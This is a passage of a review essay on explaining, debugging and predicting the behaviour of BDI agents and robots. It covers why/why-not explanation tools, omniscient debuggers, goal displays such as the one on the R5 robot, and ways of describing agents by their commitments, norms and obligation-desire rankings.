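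Every action depends on a long chain of earlier choices, so a complete answer to why the agent took it would be too long to read. For Winikoff, an explanation is an earlier point in the run where a different choice would have prevented the action. The prototype reports only the nearest such points. The developer can then ask "why?" about any part of the answer and continue back to the agent's initial goal.

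To answer "why didn't you do that?", the prototype looks for a plan for the same goal that contains the missing step. It then reports that the plan's context condition was false, that the plan failed before reaching the step, or that another plan succeeded first. If the agent took the step later, the prototype reports that instead.

### One block too many

Winikoff's example is a simulated robot that searches rooms for coloured blocks and delivers them to a drop zone in a set order, in this case red, yellow, blue. Three of its plans matter here. The capital letters are variables, and the interpreter uses the first applicable plan from the top:

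```
+!deliver : next(done)                              <-  stop
+!deliver : colour(B,C) & next(C) & not holding(B)  <-  go_to(B); pick_up; !deliver
+!deliver : holding(B) & colour(B,C) & next(C)      <-  go_to(dropzone); put_down; !deliver
```

The robot delivers the red and yellow blocks correctly. It has beliefs about two blue blocks, b2 and b3, and picks up b3. It then goes to b2 and tries to pick that up too, but fails because it can hold only one block. After this failure, it tries the next plan, carries b3 to the drop zone and finishes the job. A test that checked only the final result would therefore pass.

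The developer notices the failed action in the record and asks about it:

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Why did the robot try to pick up b2? | It had the goal of delivering, and believed that b2 was blue, that blue was next and that it wasn't holding b2. It had just reached b2. |
| Why didn't it go to the drop zone instead? | It did, immediately afterwards. |
| Why did it believe that the fetching plan's condition was true? | It had just put down the yellow block, which made blue the next colour. The rest was true already. |
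| Why did it believe that it wasn't holding b2? | This had been true since the start of the run. |

The "why not?" answer shows that the robot had the right plan available but tried another one first, so either the fetching plan's condition is wrong or the plans are in the wrong order. The last answer suggests that the condition is wrong. The result of a test for whether the robot has room for a block should change when the robot picks one up, but this one never changed, because `not holding(B)` checks only whether the robot is holding the particular block it is about to fetch. The condition should require that the robot isn't holding any block.

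The record does not show that this is the fault. Moving the delivery plan above the fetching plan would also have prevented the wasted trip, but a robot holding a block of the wrong colour could still go to fetch one of the right colour and fail to pick it up. The developer has to know what the plans are for to see that correcting the condition is the better repair.

The prototype handles only one agent with one intention at a time, and it doesn't handle plans triggered by new beliefs. Winikoff left testing it with developers to future work, but expected substantial benefits because of results with the Whyline, a tool by Ko and Myers that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about ordinary programs. The Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight for programmers using Alice, a programming environment for beginners. In one evaluation with Java, novices with the Whyline were about twice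 as fast as more experienced programmers without it. In another, with a larger program, significantly more programmers managed to debug the program with the Whyline than without it.

These are large effects on the outcome that matters to developers. However, the programs had no beliefs or goals in the BDI sense, so the results support letting developers question a recorded run but don't show whether framing the answers in terms of beliefs and goals makes them more useful.

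Asking one question after another can also take a long time. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari try to find the decisive event in one step. The developer names what the agent did and what it should have done. The method finds the plan behind the actual action, then searches the library for the plan with the most similar conditions that contains the expected action. It lists the conditions that only this second plan has and searches the record for the last event that made each of them false. In one example, a household robot orders beer instead of getting one from the fridge, and the method returns the moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge. Davies and Esfandiari evaluated the method on execution logs from three scenarios.

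### Stepping through a run, forwards and backwards

Many programmers look for faults by running a program one step at a time. They set a *breakpoint*, where the program pauses so they can inspect its state. Most debuggers for agent languages could pause only at certain points in the agent's decision cycle, and didn't show which line of code would run next.

Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs*, built a debugger for the agent language GOAL that can pause an agent at a line of code or at a step in its decision cycle. It has both options because some changes in an agent don't come from any line of its program. For example, a GOAL agent receives messages without any code that tells it to check for them. At each pause, the developer can inspect the agent's beliefs and goals alongside the code.

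More than 200 first-year computer science students at Delft University of Technology used the debugger for six weeks, working in pairs to program teams of block-delivering robots. The 94 pairs that filled in a questionnaire had spent about a quarter of their programming time in the debugger, and on average rated this kind of debugging 3.2 out of 5 for locating faults. They considered stepping through the code and inspecting the agent's state the debugger's most useful features.

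The students also ranked six aspects of agent programming by how easy they made debugging. The agent's mental state scored highest, with a mean of 4.2 out of 6, ahead of rule-based reasoning (3.7) and the decision cycle (3.6). Having multiple agents scored lowest, at 2.2. This mildly supports the BDI approach, since these novices found beliefs and goals less troublesome than most of the other aspects. But a ranking is relative, and the students may have found all six difficult.

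Koeman and colleagues conclude that agent programmers prefer their debugger to one that follows only the decision cycle. But they didn't ask for that comparison in their questionnaire, and they had no group working without the new debugger. They also didn't measure how long it took to find a fault, though they recommend that future studies do so.

Several students complained that the debugger changed the behavior they were trying to observe. When they paused one robot, the others kept collecting blocks, so the team behaved differently than it did without the debugger.

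An *omniscient* debugger avoids this by recording the whole run, so that the developer can move backwards and forwards through it afterwards. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker built one for GOAL, described in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, and showed why running a program again is often not enough. They counted how many runs of student-written programs it took to reproduce all the failures they had already seen. One run was enough for programs with one agent, but programs with three agents needed 11 on average, and a few needed up to 300, even after the researchers had excluded some extreme cases.

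Recording an agent's execution can slow it down so much that it behaves differently. Koeman and colleagues measured the slowdown with four agents playing Unreal Tournament, a fast-moving shooting game. When they stored a full copy of every state, the agents completed about 90% fewer decision cycles per minute. Storing only incoming events, changes to beliefs and goals, and the lines of code that ran reduced the loss to about 10%. Earlier omniscient debuggers for languages such as Java made programs 2 to 300 times slower. BDI agents take less work to record because the debugger can store a change of belief or goal instead of the many small computations behind it.

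The researchers ran 84 single-agent and 42 three-agent programs almost 23,000 times in total. The same failures occurred with and without recording, so developers can leave recording on without hiding the failures they are looking for, at least in programs like these.

To search the record, developers use a table with a row for each kind of belief, goal or action and a column for each step. In one example, a developer wrote a test requiring that a robot that wants to hold a block, and believes it is at that block, must eventually pick it up. When the test failed, the developer filtered the table for moments when the robot had both the goal and the belief, stepped through the code from there, and found some rules in the wrong order. The beliefs and goals helped the developer find the right moment in the run, but the developer still had to examine the code to find the fault. Koeman and colleagues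 planned a study with programmers but did not include one, so their experiments show that recording has acceptable overhead but don't establish whether it speeds up debugging.

### Different accounts for developers, designers and users

A full record contains far more than most people want to read. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, propose turning one record into accounts at three levels. Their example is a household robot that has to refuse its owner another beer because of a daily limit:

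| Level | Intended reader | What the account contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implementation | Developer | The goal arrives in reasoning cycle 11, the interpreter lists and selects a plan, and an internal action sends the owner a message. |
| Design | Designer | The goal has no applicable plan, so the robot forms an intention to deal with the failure. |
| Domain | User | The request would exceed the daily limit, so the robot refuses it. |

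Rules combine events at one level into events at the next. For instance, when the interpreter selects a plan and creates an intention for it, the design-level account records both steps as a single new intention. The prototype, which works with Jason, produces accounts only at the implementation and design levels. For the domain level, someone would have to specify which events matter to users and what causes them. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) also apply debugging work to answering questions from robots' end users.

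Yan and colleagues illustrate the developer's level with two faults they put into the robot's program. In one, they removed the step that opens the fridge. The tool's account shows that the action `get(beer)` failed and that the robot gave up its goal as a result, but not why the action failed. Jason's error message had already identified `get(beer)` as the failed step, but in the middle of a long block of code, so the tool mainly made the information easier to find.

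After a delivery, the robot should add the belief that beer is available. The researchers created the other fault by removing the line that does this, so the robot orders more beer instead of bringing one to its owner. The account shows that the robot selected the plan for an empty fridge, so a developer can work out that a belief is missing.

However, that clue comes from reading through the events, not from the tool's explanation of any one of them. At this level, the tool explains an event by finding the goal behind it. It would explain the second order by the robot's goal of getting its owner a beer, which is true but would be equally true of a correct program if the fridge were empty.

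Yan and colleagues have not tested the tool with users, and it can't yet answer "why not?" questions. The examples show that the accounts can contain useful clues, but not how often a developer who hadn't planted the faults would notice them.

### Which explanations people prefer

Researchers have done more to find out which explanations people like than whether explanations help developers find faults. If someone asks the heating agent why it shut the window, it could cite a goal (to warm the room) or a belief (that the window was open). Maaike Harbers and colleagues developed such explanations for virtual training, in which trainees need to understand why the simulated characters act as they do. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* (2011), they distinguish different types and contexts of explanation.

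In a 2010 study, Joost Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an explanation for an agent's action. Thirty people rated how useful and natural each kind of explanation was for different actions. The kind they preferred depended on the action.

Beliefs and goals also leave out why an agent chose one available option over another. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues therefore add *valuings*, which express the agent's preferences. An agent that could have bought coffee at a shop might explain that it went to the kitchen because it prefers free coffee. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko surveyed people and found that they were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. The researchers also found evidence that the single-factor explanations used in some earlier work were too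 short.

In Winikoff's later study of the coffee agent, people tended to prefer shorter answers, and there was some evidence that these also increased their trust, their sense of understanding and their confidence that the system was working correctly.

None of these studies asked people to find a fault, and preference may be a poor guide to which explanations would help them do so. A developer who is debugging a program suspects it is wrong, so an explanation that makes them more confident in it could do harm. In the block example, the decisive answer was that the robot had never been holding b2. Few people would choose that as a satisfying explanation of the robot's behaviour, but it led the developer to the condition that was wrong.

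### True answers that miss the cause

An explanation can match the record exactly and still fail to reveal the fault. The record contains what the agent did and believed, but a fault is a difference between the program and what the developer wanted, which developers rarely write down in full. Tests such as the one about picking up blocks state a small part of it. *AgentSpeaX* describes another approach, by Dennis and Oren, in which participants with different views of a run gradually reveal them to each other. A developer could then find the point where the run departed from what they expected.

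Some faults have causes outside the agent. Suppose the heating agent keeps running the window motor because a stuck sensor reports that the window is open. If the developer asks why the motor is running, the agent can correctly cite its goal of a warm room and its belief that the window is open. When asked why it believes this, it can correctly cite the sensor. These answers help the developer by identifying which sensor to check, but the developer has to look at the window to discover that the belief is false.

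Failed actions raise the same difficulty. Yan and colleagues leave the causes of these failures unexplained because the agent may have no information about them. Winikoff's prototype can explain why the robot failed to pick up b2, but only because he gave it a separate description of the environment that specifies when each action succeeds. Developers of physical robots can't count on having such a complete description.

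A badly ordered plan library is a harder fault to spot. Under Winikoff's definition, the answer to "why did you do that?" covers the chosen plan and the plans listed above it. If a poor plan comes first, the answer is only that its condition was true. A better plan further down may also have been applicable, but the developer won't learn this without asking why the agent didn't take the actions in that plan.

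*Ex-Plan* has more trouble with this case. Davies and Esfandiari assume that if the agent didn't use the expected plan, at least one of that plan's conditions was false. In the block example, all the delivery plan's conditions were true when the robot set off for the second block. No event ruled the plan out, so the method can't give a correct explanation.

Explanations can also fail to reveal a missing step. Hindriks treats "why don't you believe this?" as asking why the agent believes the opposite. Winikoff objects that the agent may lack a belief because it never did something that would have produced it. Under his definition, answering the question therefore also involves searching the plan library for steps that could have produced the belief and explaining why the agent didn't take them. He warns that these answers are speculative and that there may be many of them. The search also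 won't find a step that the developer forgot to include in any plan.

How informative an answer is also depends on how the developer divided the program into plans. Winikoff, Padgham and Harland found that students tended to write one large plan meant to handle every contingency internally. The context condition of such a plan would be true in almost any situation, so citing it would give the developer very little information.

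Finally, a fault may lie in how two intentions interact, as when the heating agent's plans for warmth and fresh air undo each other's effects. Each action has a true explanation in terms of a sensible goal, so the developer has to ask about both intentions together to find the fault. Winikoff's prototype doesn't support such questions.

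## Does a live display of an agent's goals improve understanding?

A live display shows an agent's current goal while the agent is acting, so anyone watching can connect the goal to the action. A developer who questions a recorded run, by contrast, has to know which moment to ask about. In 2017, Wortham and colleagues tested a live display on people who mostly had no experience of robots. Participants described the robot's behaviour much more accurately with the display than without it, but even with it their descriptions were not very accurate.

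### The R5 robot and its display

R5 is a cheap robot on tracks that searches an area for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. It finds obstacles with infrared and ultrasound, and people by their body heat. Its program has six *drives*, which are goals with priorities. Each drive has a *releaser*, a condition that must hold before the drive can take effect, and a drive with a higher priority can interrupt a lower one partway through its steps. Here they are, with the highest priority at the top:

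| Drive | When it takes effect | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sleep | Near an obstacle, unless the robot is confirming that it has found a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | The robot senses heat near an obstacle, some distance from the last person it found | Moves and flashes lights to encourage the person to move around |
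| Emergency Avoid | An obstacle is very close | Reverses a little and turns |
| Roam | Whenever the robot is awake | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

The priority of Sleep starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept.

R5 runs Instinct, which is a reactive planner, not a BDI architecture. Instinct has explicit goals and priorities, and its releasers resemble context conditions, but it has no separate stores of beliefs and intentions. The results may apply to displays of a BDI agent's current goal, since a BDI interpreter could output that just as easily. They don't show whether people could follow a display of the agent's beliefs, or of several half-finished intentions at once.

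Instinct reports when each element of the plan runs, succeeds, fails, is still in progress or meets an error, and what it senses. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and highlights the elements in use. An element glows according to how often the planner has recently called it, then gradually dims (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019, *Robots That Make Sense*). For the video experiment, the researchers hid most of the tree, leaving little more than the six drives and their names.

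### What people understood

In the video experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute film of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. About half saw a version with the display. The researchers matched the two groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers.

In the live experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot for at least three minutes. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others over three days.

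| | Video, no display | Video, display | Live, no display | Live, display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean accuracy, reported as out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean rating of its intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

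The display raised accuracy by about one and a half points in both experiments, and chance alone would rarely produce gains that large (*p* = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 for the live robot). Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) had called the video experiment a small pilot in *What Does the Robot Think?*, so it matters that the gain was nearly the same with the live robot.

The accuracy score comes from written answers to questions about what the robot was doing, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher gave each answer 2 points if it was accurate, 1 if it was partly accurate and 0 otherwise. The researcher didn't know which group each participant was in, though an answer that used the drives' names could have revealed it. Because nobody else marked the answers, we can't tell how much the scores depend on one person's idea of "partly accurate".

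The reported scale for the live experiment may also be wrong. The researchers left the question about stopping out of the video scores because it turned out to be ambiguous, which makes the maximum 6. They reworded the question and included it in the live experiment, which should make the maximum 8, but they still give the scale as 0 to 6. If it was really 8, the people who saw the live display averaged 44%, not 59%. The comparison between the groups holds either way.

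Scores also varied more among people who saw the display, which suggests that it helped some far more than others. Wortham and colleagues quote people with science or technology degrees who saw the display and still badly misunderstood R5. One thought it was mapping the area and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture.

Some of the improvement may have come from reading the labels. Participants were asked why the lights flashed, and the words "Detect Human" lit up on the screen when they did. Reading labels is a legitimate way to learn about a robot, but only if the labels are accurate. This one is slightly inaccurate, because the heat sensor also responds to animals. Wortham and colleagues didn't try McDermott's renaming test, which would give the drives meaningless names. Any remaining improvement would then have to come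 from seeing when each drive was active.

However, the display's labels were not always enough for people to understand the robot's behaviour. The display highlighted Sleep whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one person who saw the display in the video gave sleep as the reason for stopping.

The questionnaire asked people to describe and explain what R5 did, not to predict what it would do next, so the results are only indirect evidence about prediction. People's sense of how well they understood R5 also didn't match their accuracy very closely. In the video experiment, the display made people more accurate but not much more likely to say they understood the objective. In the live experiment, 89% of those who saw the display said they understood, although their mean accuracy was 59% at best. Some of them may have been right about the objective but wrong about the details.

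### Does the display make a robot seem to think?

In Wortham and colleagues' video experiment, 15 of the 23 people who saw the display said the robot, R5, was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who didn't. The researchers had expected people who saw how R5's behaviour was produced to describe it in less human terms. The two groups rated its intelligence about the same. The researchers suggest that people assume it is easy to find one's way around a room, and were surprised by how many steps the robot needed.

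Their popular article in The Conversation, *How to design trustworthy robot butlers*, calls this result encouraging because it suggests that a robot can be openly a machine and still engage people. It also says that people who saw the display were twice as sure that the robot was thinking. But the question allowed only yes or no, so it measured how many people thought so, not how sure they were.

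The evidence for this effect is weak. It only just reached the usual threshold for significance in the video experiment (*p* = 0.050). The difference in the live experiment was in the same direction but smaller, and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.50). When Wortham and colleagues asked the question again in a later experiment with a phone app, 11 of 21 people in one group and 10 of 20 in the other said yes.

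A display may have more effect when the robot already looks human. In *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*, Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues (2024) report preliminary evidence from a pilot study with the humanoid robot Pepper that people may have attributed more agency to the robot when it displayed its goals.

### Spoken decisions and a phone app

A screen isn't always practical, so in *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot announce its decisions aloud. In initial experiments, this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had, but it had no significant effect on their emotional response.

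Wortham later repeated the basic finding with larger, international samples recruited online, and also tested the robot with a simple bee-like cover. People considered the bee more intelligent and likeable than the plain robot, even though the two behaved almost identically. They also described the bee more accurately, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew their attention away from the display, which made the display less helpful. A live display may therefore be less useful when the machine itself is eye-catching.

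The phone app shows R5's drives next to the robot in the camera picture. Rotsidis and colleagues ran an experiment with 45 people, some of whom watched the robot through the app and others without it. The paper's tables are inconsistent with its description of the method about which group had the app. If the tables are right, people with the app rated the robot as more alive (3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.39), livelier and friendlier. Seventeen of 20 said they would trust a robot like it in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without the app.

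These results are about attitudes. The researchers expected the app to make people's understanding more accurate, but they did not score the written answers as they had in the earlier experiments. In the sample of answers they quote, two people from one group and one from the other thought R5 was taking pictures.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent team appears to have repeated the R5 experiments, but some have tested similar displays. The most relevant result is partly negative. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, showed people videos in which someone tries to teach a robot the name of a cup and fails. The 122 people whose answers they analysed had to explain what had gone wrong:

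- The person didn't turn the marker on the cup towards the camera, and the robot recognises objects only by their markers.
- The person said "It is a cup", but the robot understands only "This is a cup".
- The person named the cup before showing it, and the robot accepts these steps only in the opposite order.

Some people saw a live display of the camera picture, the words the robot had recognised and an icon for its current state. Others watched an instruction video about how the robot works before they started. The rest saw both or neither.

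The display alone did not help people explain the errors. Hindemith and colleagues think it made the errors of wording and order harder to explain, although the drop was not statistically significant. The instruction video alone made no significant difference overall. People who had both the display and the video explained significantly more errors than any other group.

This doesn't contradict the R5 results, because R5's display showed the robot's goals in words, while this one used icons that people had to interpret. Explaining a particular error is also a different task from describing what a robot is doing. But the result means that a display can show a robot's true state and still fail to help people who don't know how the robot works.

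People who explained all three errors also rated the robot as less humanlike than those who explained none. Hindemith and colleagues object to explaining robots in BDI terms. They believe that explanations citing a robot's goals give people unrealistic expectations of its cognitive abilities, but they did not test this. Adults in an earlier study preferred such explanations.

More recent studies have mostly measured how people feel about a display. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026), home robots worked out of sight while people received either spoken and visual updates or none. With updates, the share of people's attention on the task rose from 15.8% to 84.6%, and 83% preferred the updates. Task completion time did not reliably change.

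*SHRIMP* (2026) comes closer to what a developer does. People told a robot how to do household tasks such as setting a table. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit the robot's plan than when they couldn't see it. Some compared the plan with what they had meant, and one described using the plan to reword a step, which is a simple form of debugging. The transparency result is based on people's ratings, though, not on a count of the mistakes they found.

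*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a standard questionnaire, developed with 1,223 participants, that should make transparency ratings easier to compare. But it measures *perceived* transparency, so someone who confidently misunderstands a robot could still give it a high score.

### Would it help the developer?

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Robot transparency*, state that designers struggle to work out what their own robots are doing just by watching them. They argue that a live display, together with a graphical way of designing the robot's behaviour, makes robots more transparent to designers too. But their experiments tested observers who had not built the robot. Only 14 of the 45 people in the video experiment and 11 of the 55 in the live one were programmers, and the researchers don't report the programmers' results separately.

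R5's developer would already know much of what the display taught visitors, such as that R5 has a drive called Detect Human, but would learn when each drive is active. For example, R5 might be standing still beside a wall because it has gone to sleep, as intended, or because it has jammed and is waiting for help. The display shows which drive stopped it.

The results from Hindemith and colleagues give some reason to think a live display would help developers. Developers already have the background knowledge that made the display useful, and much more of it than a short video can provide. But this is an inference from people who had never programmed that robot.

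A developer who knows the active drive can't always predict the next one. Two copies of R5 could be roaming towards the same wall, but only one might stop to sleep, because its Sleep priority has had longer to rise. To predict this, the developer would need to see the current priorities as well as the highlighted drive.

Rotsidis and colleagues describe a fault that ABOD3 should make easier to notice, in which two parts of a plan keep triggering each other or undoing each other's work. If the heating agent had such a display, its goals of warmth and fresh air would light up in turn as it shut and opened the window. The developer could see the conflict without asking about each goal separately. The display would help less if a plan were missing a step, because it can highlight only the steps that are there.

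## Do roles, norms and commitments make agents more predictable?

People often predict what others will do without knowing what they are thinking. A customer who has never met a particular bank clerk can predict that the clerk will ask for identification, because the job requires it. Several researchers have proposed describing agents in this way, by the roles they fill, the commitments they have made to others, and the norms that apply to them, which are rules about what they must, may or must not do. Such a description can help people predict what an agent will do even if they can't read its program. But the predictions can fail if the agent is unwilling or unable to do what these require.

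### A welding robot's promises

In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) proposed building software from agents that inform one another of facts, make requests, and promise or decline to act. The idea comes from philosophical speech act theory, which treats speaking as a kind of action. Someone who promises to mow the lawn, for example, describes what they will do and also takes on an obligation to do it.

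Shoham's agents have beliefs and capabilities but no desires or goals. Instead of a BDI agent's intentions, they have obligations, which they owe to someone. A decision is an obligation that an agent owes to itself, so the agent is free to change it. The agent can't cancel an obligation to another party, which lasts until that party releases the agent or the agent realises that it can no longer fulfil the obligation. An obligation to someone else should therefore be a safer basis for prediction than a decision.

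Shoham gives the example of Calvin, a welding robot in a car factory. At 8:00, Calvin promises to weld ten car bodies that day for Alfred, who handles regular orders. At 12:15, Brenda, who handles special orders, asks Calvin to commit to welding four more cars for her. Calvin refuses because six of Alfred's cars are still waiting. Anyone who knew about the promise could have predicted the refusal.

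Brenda asks Alfred to release Calvin, but he also refuses. She then appeals to Dashiel, the program that coordinates the plant. Dashiel orders Calvin to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows. Someone who knew only what Calvin had promised would now make the wrong prediction. To get it right, they would also have to know who can overrule a promise and that Brenda was likely to ask.

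Shoham implemented a simple language of this kind, AGENT-0, in which the developer writes rules for taking on commitments. One rule might be to do whatever a friend requests. Before the agent commits to an action, the interpreter checks that the agent is capable of it and hasn't already committed to refrain from it. The interpreter then carries out the action at the scheduled time, so a developer can look in the agent's list of commitments to see what it is due to do and when.

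If a new belief implies that an AGENT-0 agent can't perform an action it has committed to, the interpreter deletes the commitment. Shoham recommends that developers program the agent to notify whoever was relying on the commitment, but AGENT-0 doesn't enforce this. AGENT-0 agents also believe everything other agents tell them, so one false message can lead the interpreter to delete a commitment while the other party is still waiting for the action.

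### Commitments that outsiders can check

A developer can inspect their own agent's commitments, but the other agents in a market belong to other companies, which may keep their programs secret. Early agent communication languages took little account of this. In Arcol, which France Télécom developed, an agent could tell another agent something only if it believed the statement and thought the other agent did not.

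Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that such definitions don't suit most applications, because there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. Suppose a seller agent reports that it has a printer in stock when it has none. To tell whether it broke Arcol's rule, someone would have to know whether it believed its own message. Its program may have no belief store, and if it has one, the entry `in_stock(printer)` might mean that a printer is on the shelf, or only that the catalogue lists one.

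Singh's alternative is to define messages by the public commitments they create. These are commitments to another agent, unlike the commitment strategies that govern how long an agent keeps its own intentions. Each has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition comes true. In a sale, a seller agent might make two such commitments when it offers a printer for £90:

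```
C(seller, buyer, paid(90) by Wednesday,    delivered(printer) by Friday)
C(seller, buyer, paid(90) but no delivery by Friday,  refunded(90) by Monday)
```

The table follows the sale to a breach.

| Event | What the seller owes | What the buyer owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday: the seller makes the offer | Delivery by Friday, if the buyer pays by Wednesday | Nothing |
| Monday: the buyer accepts | The same | £90 by Wednesday |
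| Tuesday: the buyer pays | Delivery by Friday, unconditionally | Nothing |
| Friday ends with no delivery | A refund by Monday | Nothing |

By Saturday, anyone with a record of these events can work out that the seller is in breach and owes £90, without seeing its program. In a system with dozens of agents, this could save a developer a lot of searching by identifying the agent that broke its commitment.

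A breached commitment doesn't identify the fault. A seller agent that fails to deliver a printer may have run out of stock, lost the order or sold the last one to another buyer, and its developer needs a log or the agent's beliefs and goals to find out which. Nobody could have predicted the breach from the commitments alone, because they would have been the same for a seller that was about to deliver.

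*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four-part form of commitment in a design for software teams of people and agents. For example, a testing agent commits to giving a coding agent test results once the coding agent has submitted its changes. If the results don't arrive, the breach triggers a new commitment, such as one that passes the task to a human reviewer. Developers would therefore not have to foresee every failure. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agents but leave experiments on teams and commitments to future work.

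Claiming that someone is in breach requires evidence. In the sale of a printer, a computer can log the offer and the acceptance because they are messages, but the printer's arrival is not a message. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, point out that systems of rewards require evidence that someone complied, while systems of punishments require evidence that someone didn't. If nobody records whether the printer arrived, the seller gets neither a reward for delivering it nor a penalty for failing to. The designer of a market has to decide who must prove what before "breach" has a definite meaning.

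### Mapping who depends on whom

Agents also depend on each other for things that nobody has promised. Yu's *Agent-Oriented Modelling* describes i\*, a method for mapping such dependencies before anyone builds the system. Each actor on the map may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The goals on the map are ascribed to the actors rather than built into them.

The map distinguishes four kinds of dependency, which differ in how much freedom they leave. Yu's example is a patient who receives treatment at home with the help of remote monitoring:

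| Dependency | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The patient depends on a healthcare provider to treat an illness. | How the provider does it |
| Task | The provider depends on the patient to follow a treatment plan. | Details within the limits of the plan |
| Resource | The provider depends on the patient for monitoring data. | Nothing that still needs a decision |
| Softgoal, a goal with no sharp test of success | The patient depends on the provider for a flexible plan. | What counts as flexible enough, which the patient judges |

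A designer can use the kind of dependency to decide what to try to predict. If the provider accepts the goal of treating the illness, the patient can expect treatment but can't predict its form. If the patient accepts the task of following a plan, the provider can also predict roughly what the patient will do each day.

Yu states that an actor's dependencies and interests offer only hints about its behaviour. The map of dependencies is more useful for working out what happens if those hints are wrong. For each dependency, a designer can ask whether the other actor needs something in return, and whether there is a backup if the dependency fails. In the printer sale, a seller that relies on the buyer's repeat orders has a reason to deliver, and a buyer that knows of another shop will suffer less if the seller doesn't deliver.

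The first of these questions assumes that actors pursue their own interests rationally, which Yu calls a convenient idealisation. A seller agent with a bug may fail to deliver even though it loses a customer as a result. Yu illustrates the method with the home-care case but doesn't test whether people who use such maps predict behaviour more accurately.

### Which wins, the obligation or the desire?

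Suppose a seller agent has one printer left. Ada has paid for it, and Ben now offers more. The agent is obliged to give Ada the printer, but a developer can't predict whether it will without knowing how it resolves conflicts between obligations and desires.

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues introduced in 2001, has components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains if-then rules, and the developer ranks the components in advance. The agent starts from what it has observed and applies the highest-ranking rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion doesn't contradict anything it has already concluded. It adds that conclusion and repeats the process until no rule produces anything new.

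Here are rules for the seller, which has no relevant intentions yet:

```
belief:      deliver(Ada)      ->  not deliver(Ben)
belief:      deliver(Ben)      ->  not deliver(Ada)
obligation:  paid(Ada)         ->  deliver(Ada)
desire:      offers_more(Ben)  ->  deliver(Ben)
```

In both of the following runs, beliefs rank highest and the agent has observed that Ada has paid and that Ben offers more. Neither belief rule applies at the start, because the agent hasn't yet concluded that it will deliver to anyone.

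| Step | Obligations rank above desires | Desires rank above obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ada has paid, so deliver to Ada. | Ben offers more, so deliver to Ben. |
| 2 | There is one printer, so don't deliver to Ben. | There is one printer, so don't deliver to Ada. |
| 3 | Block the desire to sell to Ben. | Block the obligation to Ada. |
| Result | Ada gets the printer. | Ben gets the printer. |

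Broersen and colleagues call the first sort of agent social and the second selfish. If beliefs always come first, the other three components can be ranked in six ways. The position of intentions matters too. A social seller that ranked intentions above obligations would still send the printer to Ben if it had formed the intention to do so before Ada paid.

A developer who knows everything the seller believes, wants and owes therefore still needs the ranking to predict who gets the printer. The ranking is easy to learn because it takes one line to write down and doesn't change while the program runs, unlike the list of plans that the agent on its way home had already tried.

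A ranking this simple can also produce poor behaviour because it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. A social agent will honour a trivial obligation at the expense of something it wants very badly. The ranking also can't settle conflicts within a component. If Ada and Carl have both paid for the last printer, both obligations have the same rank, so the developer has to rank individual rules as well. With hundreds of rules, the ranking would no longer be easy to remember.

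An agent that ranks its obligations first may still break them by accident. Dam and colleagues want their agents to check norms when adopting goals, when choosing plans and while acting. For example, an agent discards a plan that would write secret access keys into a program, because a norm forbids it. In another case, the agent's plan for logging events complies with every norm, but a badly configured library also records users' internet addresses. Only the check during execution can catch this. Anyone who relied on the norms to predict that the agent would never record those addresses would have been wrong, even though the agent was trying to comply.

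### Scripts for a sale

The agents described so far work out what to do before acting. Giovanni Sileno and Alexander Boer, who study computational models of law, start from the observation that people in familiar situations usually skip this step and repeat an established course of action, or *script*.

Boer and Sileno draw on the economist Ronald Heiner, who compared how hard a decision is with how competent the agent is to make it. When the difficulty far exceeds the competence, the agent will generally do better over time by following simple rules than by trying to find the best option. Following rules also makes its behaviour easier to predict, which helps everyone who deals with it. For instance, there are many valid ways to conclude a sale, but a supermarket accommodates only one, so customers and staff know what to expect.

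A plan in a BDI agent's library also saves deliberation, but it covers only one agent's part. A script gives parts to several agents at once. Boer and Sileno describe each part, or role, by what the agent playing it brings to the situation. For a buyer, this might be:

- *commitments*, or what it wants, such as to own the printer and pay what it owes
- *expectations*, or what it believes about the world, such as that the seller will deliver
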